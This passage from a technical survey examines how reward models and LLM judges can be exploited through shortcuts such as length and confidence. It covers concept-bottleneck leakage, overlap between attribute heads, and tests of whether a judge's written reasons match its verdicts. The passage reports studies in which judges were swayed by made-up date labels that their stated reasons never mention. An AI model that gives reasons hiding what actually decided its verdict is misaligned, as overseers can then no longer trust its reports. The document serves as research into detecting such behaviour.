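These methods differ in what the developer must know and how much work they take. The table leaves out accuracy because the base models and training data differ too much to rank the methods meaningfully.

| Method | What the developer must identify | Work beyond the preference pairs | Tested under optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Length | Counting tokens | Reinforcement learning |
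| PRISM | Every shortcut to penalise | Model ratings of shortcuts | Best-of-8 and direct preference training |
| CROME | No shortcuts | Model-written edits | Best-of-n, up to 32 |
| CausalRM | No shortcuts | None | Reinforcement learning |
| DynaCF | Surface cues to edit | Writing the rules | No |
| HARVE | Types of flawed answer | Expert-checked pairs of answers | No |
| Mechanistic reward shaping | Each shortcut to remove | Model-written contrasting answers | Best-of-64 |
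| Quality labels | The qualities that matter | Ratings, reasons or step labels | Both, for some methods |

#### Knowledge and labour

Quality labels are more useful when the developer doesn't know which shortcut a policy will find. A correctness rating can penalize invented authority or padding even if nobody thought to list them, provided the annotator isn't fooled. Shortcut labels are more reliable when annotators favor the shortcut themselves. If every annotator likes long answers, their correctness ratings may be skewed, but a token count will still be accurate.

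Methods that target the shortcut itself usually need far less human labour. HARVE is the exception among them, since two attorneys helped write its professional questions and good answers, and three law students reviewed the pairs. Even so, it had only 784 professional pairs and used a fifth of them to find directions, a small fraction of the annotation behind HelpSteer2.

#### Where the pressure goes

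Removing one shortcut can increase the optimization pressure on the others, as in Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty experiment. A small calculation shows why strengthening the reward for quality might work differently. Suppose substance, length and confidence are independent and normally distributed in the original model's answers, each with a variance of 1, and the reward is a weighted sum of the three. At a KL divergence of 2, the ideal policy shifts their averages by a combined distance of 2, with each shift proportional to its weight.

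| Score | Rise in substance | Rise in length | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance + length + confidence | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Length removed | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Weight on substance doubled | 1.63 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Both changes | 1.79 | 0 | 0.89 |

Removing length from the reward improves substance but also makes the answers more confident, because the same amount of optimisation now goes into fewer features. Doubling the weight on substance reduces the pressure on both shortcuts, length and confidence, even though the developer never identified the second. Combining the two changes raises substance the most.

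The published experiments can't show how closely real reward models follow this pattern. ODIN and PRISM both tracked length in their policies, but neither tracked confidence or sycophancy in its main results. The third row also assumes that quality labels double the weight on substance, which may require adding an attribute head's output to the score.

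## Whether the labelled outputs mean what their labels say

Extra labels also make a reward model easier to inspect, because a developer can read a correctness score or a written reason alongside the total score. This helps only if the output measures what its label says and the total depends on it. But scores with different names often measure much the same thing, and language models that judge answers often give reasons that omit the cue that changed their verdict.

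### Scores inside and beside the total

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of named qualities, called concepts, and computes the final score from those alone. ArmoRM comes close to this design because its score is a weighted sum of the outputs of named heads. SMORM-F has attribute heads alongside its preference head but doesn't use them to compute the score.

An accurate labelled output can still be misleading, because the score beside it may not use the same information. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 language models as judges on pairs where the worse answer looks better. The models' verdicts matched human labels 45.6% of the time, while small classifiers trained on the same models' internal activations matched them 84.6% of the time. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9% on these pairs, so the classifiers may have relied heavily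 on length. They still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, compared with 50.7% for classifiers trained on shuffled labels. The models therefore contained information about quality that their verdicts didn't reflect.

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that information can be read from a network, that changing the network's activations changes its verdict, and that the network used the information to reach its verdict. They provide evidence for the first two but not the third. An accurate correctness head supports only the first claim.

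### Concept leakage

A bottleneck stops information from bypassing the named scores, but a concept's score can still carry information that its label doesn't contain. This is called concept leakage.

Suppose a head trained on yes-or-no correctness labels gives 0.95 to a long correct answer and 0.85 to a short correct one. Both scores round to "correct". If correctness has a weight of 5 in the total, the long answer leads by 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance that people prefer it. A developer would attribute this lead to correctness, although length caused it.

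*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

H(*y* | *c*) − H(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*),

where *y* is the final label, *c* is the yes-or-no concept label, *ĉ* is the model's continuous score, and H is the entropy that remains once the values after the bar are known. In pairs where both answers are correct, *c* gives no clue about which one people chose, so the first term is 1 bit. If people choose the longer answer 75% of the time and *ĉ* is always higher for the longer answer, the second term is 0.81 bits. The leakage is 0.19 bits.

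*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that leakage can also occur between concepts. For example, a clarity score might rise whenever the arithmetic is right. Training the concepts and the preference together encourages both kinds of leakage, because any change to a concept score that helps predict people's choices lowers the preference loss.

One remedy for leakage is to round the concept scores to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts had no connection to the final label. A model with continuous concept scores classified the data accurately, which it could only do through leakage. Rounding the scores reduced its accuracy to about 50%. But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage can persist with rounded scores, and also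 with scores trained to be uncorrelated. In a reward model, rounding would also erase real differences between two good answers.

Concept scores can leak even when they are accurate, so checking accuracy isn't enough to detect leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's concept scores. If the second predicts the final label better, the scores contain extra information. With human ratings, though, the model's scores might do better just because they are less noisy than a single annotator's, so a developer would need to average several ratings per answer before attributing the difference to leakage.

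*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a different test, which shuffles the concept labels among the examples and retrains the model. If predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance. The paper's own image classifier passed, but an existing method whose final layer takes continuous concept scores as input leaked strongly. For preference pairs, chance is 50%. Higher accuracy after shuffling would show that the design permits leakage, but not how much the model trained on the real labels leaks.

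### A reward model built as a bottleneck

Laguna and colleagues, whose rule for choosing which labels to collect appeared earlier, used a concept bottleneck for their reward model. An existing language model, LLaMA-2 7B, converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, from which a small network predicts a mean and a variance for each of ten concepts, including correctness, verbosity and safety. As in ArmoRM, the reward is a weighted sum of the concept scores, and the prompt determines the weights. Training gives equal importance to predicting the concept labels and the overall preference.

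The team plotted the rule's advantage over random selection as learning curves but didn't say how many labels the rule saved. The saving may depend on the language model. With Llama 3 8B, whose pretraining data probably included the same dataset, extra concept labels made little or no difference.

The experiment can't show whether the bottleneck reduces accuracy, because Laguna and colleagues computed the preferences as a linear combination of GPT-4o's ten concept judgments rather than collecting them separately. Nothing outside the ten concepts could affect the preference, so a bottleneck couldn't discard anything relevant to it. They also warn that concept bottlenecks can leak, but they didn't test theirs for leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) provides one measure, which has been tested mostly on synthetic data.

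### Whether differently named scores are distinct

The *reward-lens* audit compared the internal directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The cosines ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM and from 0.53 to 0.92 in a Skywork model that outputs a single score. ArmoRM therefore separates some qualities better, but its directions for at least one pair are nearly identical.

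The audit also listed the ten network components that contributed most to the score for each quality. Any two of ArmoRM's lists shared six to eight components, while Skywork's shared nine or ten. This suggests ArmoRM processes the qualities somewhat more separately. But a large contribution did not mean the score depended on the component. When the audit replaced each component's activity with its activity on the other answer in the pair, the average rank correlation between the components' contributions and the effects on the score was −0.03 in ArmoRM and −0.26 in Skywork. This comparison used only one answer pair per quality, so the exact figures mean little.

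Named heads also don't seem to make the total score more robust. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested 26 reward models on altered versions of RM-Bench. On chat questions, ArmoRM's preferences weakened significantly under two of ten kinds of change. A newer Skywork model that outputs a single score weakened under the same two.

Language models that rate answers on several criteria have a similar problem. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. Scores on most of the criteria had rank correlations above 0.93 with each other. Together, the five scores left much of the variation in the overall verdict unexplained, from 26% for GPT-4o-mini to about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode.

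Developers can run the same regression on a reward model with attribute heads, predicting the preference score from the heads' outputs. If the outputs explain little of the variation in the score, they are a poor guide to it. Even if they explain most of it, they may have no influence on the score, because outputs computed from the same representation can be correlated without affecting each other.

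Highly correlated heads may also be accurate. Human ratings of correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so accurate predictions of them should also be highly correlated. Accurate heads can correlate more strongly than the ratings do, because random errors weaken the correlation between ratings. Helpfulness and coherence ratings correlate at 0.50, but the underlying correlation would be about 0.77, given the reliabilities estimated earlier for three annotators and assuming the errors in the two ratings are unrelated.

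### Checking a head by changing the answer

Correlations can't show which feature a head responds to. *RATE* (2024) explains why comparing a reward model's average scores for answers with and without some attribute is also misleading. If the cheerful answers in a dataset also have fewer typos, a model that penalizes typos but ignores cheerfulness will appear to reward cheerfulness. *RATE* therefore rewrites answers to change one attribute and measures how the reward changes.

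Suppose a tester makes two edits to the wrong €52 answer to the jacket question. One adds a unit of length and leaves the error in place. The other corrects the error and keeps the length the same. Let *s* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *l* be length. The tester applies both edits to three reward models:

- The first has a correctness head, *s*, beside a preference score of 0.2*s* + *l*.
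- The second is a leaky bottleneck whose correctness score and total are both *s* + 0.6*l*.
- The third is a sound bottleneck whose correctness score and total are both *s*.

| Reward model | Longer: correctness score | Longer: total | Error fixed: correctness score | Error fixed: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head beside the score | 0 | +1 | +1 | +0.2 |
| Leaky bottleneck | +0.6 | +0.6 | +1 | +1 |
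| Sound bottleneck | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

A tester who looked only at the correctness scores would approve the first model, even though its total rises five times as much for length as for correctness. The leaky bottleneck would pass if the tester's only edit were to fix the error. To find both faults, the tester has to make both edits and check both the correctness scores and the totals.

The tester can also change a head's input directly by moving the hidden state in the direction that raises the correctness score. In the first model, raising that score by 1 this way raises the total by only 0.2. The edit that Fein and colleagues used against the bias towards unhedged answers is a test of this kind. Hedging the correct answers had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Removing the uncertainty direction shrank the penalty, which is evidence that the reward depended on that direction. A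 direction can carry several features at once, though, so this kind of test works best alongside edits to the text.

Many tests of judges check only whether the verdict stays the same when the content does. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether the verdict changes when the content changes. Seven language models judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and human annotators decided which edits to the content should change the verdict. When the judges were set to be about equally stable, their verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed them, but changed under only 31.9% of the edits that should have.

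The judges noticed more often when a claim was changed to cover more cases ("in all hospitals" instead of "in this hospital") than when it was made more certain ("lowers costs" instead of "may lower costs"). The difference averaged 12 points and was in the same direction for all seven judges. Crowdworkers had similar trouble with confident answers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, so a factuality head trained on either kind of label could have the same weakness.

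### Whether the reason decides the verdict

A written reason is faithful if it reflects what determined the verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this by attaching made-up labels to answers and then swapping them. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950 than when the dates were swapped. None of its reasons mentioned the dates. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and its reasons didn't mention the dates either.

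A recent date could be a sensible reason to trust a factual answer, but then the judge's explanation should mention it. Two of the six judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, mentioned the dates in about half of their explanations on factual questions, but still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Their explanations almost never mentioned the dates on creative writing. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier test of two judges, no explanation mentioned the label.

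These results don't transfer directly to the generative reward models described earlier, which write their critique before their verdict. Marioriyad and colleagues' output format put the chosen answer before the reason, so the reason came too late to affect the choice. According to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), when a judge reasons first, the text of its reasoning already commits to a verdict, and the final verdict merely copies it.

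Writing the reason first allows it to affect the verdict, but outcome-only training doesn't ensure that it will. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that such training can make reasoning models more accurate without making their answers depend more on the written reasoning. Training on a small set of expert reasoning examples helped, as did adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer.

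The direct test is to alter the model's stated reason and see whether its verdict changes. For the jacket question, a tester could replace "this answer wrongly adds the two discounts" with "this answer applies both discounts correctly" and let the model continue to its verdict. If the model still rejects the €52 answer without explanation, the critique probably had little influence. *RFEval* (2026) uses a similar test for reasoning models. It counts reasoning as faithful only if the change affects the later reasoning or the answer and the whole output remains consistent. A model can therefore pass if it notices the planted error, says so and returns to its original verdict.

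A critique can reflect a shortcut even when it fully determines the verdict. For example, the model might search a long answer less carefully for errors. Its critique would then contain only sensible points and the verdict would follow from them, but which points it found would have depended on the answer's length. Testers should therefore also edit the answer's style and check whether the critique changes.

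Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to prevent this by making the judge collect evidence before it forms a preference. The judge writes notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, can't edit the notes afterwards, and scores the answers from the notes alone. They tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of summaries, after padding one summary in each pair with redundant text.

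| Instructions to the judge | Shift towards the padded summary | Reasons that echo the padding, such as praise for detail |
|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict and a brief reason | 4 to 11 points | 30% to 55% |
| Consider four criteria | 9 to 14 points | 48% to 70% |
| Collect fixed evidence first | 0 to 2 points | 15% to 26% |

Listing criteria made the judges more susceptible to padding. The published prompt for that version puts the verdict before the explanation, so it may not have tested the effect of reasoning before the verdict. Collecting evidence first worked much better. These judges also called far more comparisons a tie, so part of the gain may come from caution. A tie is the right verdict for two equivalent summaries, but the same caution could hide real differences in other comparisons. The study reports no confidence intervals and covers only summaries.

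### What interpretability costs

A team that sees a high correctness score may be falsely reassured and skip checks that it would have run on an unexplained total score. The risk is greatest during policy training, when the policy may find answers that the correctness and preference heads both score too highly, since both heads use the same representation.

A bottleneck can also lose accuracy, because people can't always name what they like. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated this loss using real decisions about 2.8 million texts, such as which papers a conference accepted and which stories readers upvoted. They compared models given the full text with models given only its scores on named criteria, which four search methods had proposed. In code, maths, journalism and law, the criteria captured at least 85% of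 the preference that could be predicted, but in fields such as creative writing and peer review they captured as little as 61%.

These figures already account for useful criteria that the search may have missed, so adding a few more heads probably wouldn't close the gap. The team also tried to remove spurious features from the comparison, but some of what the criteria missed could still be shortcuts that a developer would want to remove. Emphasising the named criteria more strongly made the models lose more of the preference that the criteria didn't cover.

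A concept bottleneck that matches an ordinary reward model on creative writing is suspect, because its concept scores may carry information that their labels don't describe, a problem called leakage. A developer could instead add a separate, explicitly unnamed score to the total. This would show how much of each decision the named concepts explain, but the unnamed score would need the same tests for shortcuts as any other reward model.

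Finally, someone has to set the weights. Suppose one answer scores 3 for correctness and 1 for clarity, and another scores 2 and 3. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first wins 2.4 to 2.3. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the second wins 2.4 to 2.2. People who agree on every concept score can still disagree about which answer is better, and a specialist and a beginner might reasonably want different weights.

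Weights learned from preferences reflect the annotators' trade-offs, including any preference for longer answers. They can also be nearly arbitrary when concepts overlap. If the correctness and helpfulness scores are almost identical, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 rank answers almost exactly as weights of 0.1 and 0.9 do. The first set of weights therefore doesn't prove that the model prioritizes correctness over helpfulness.
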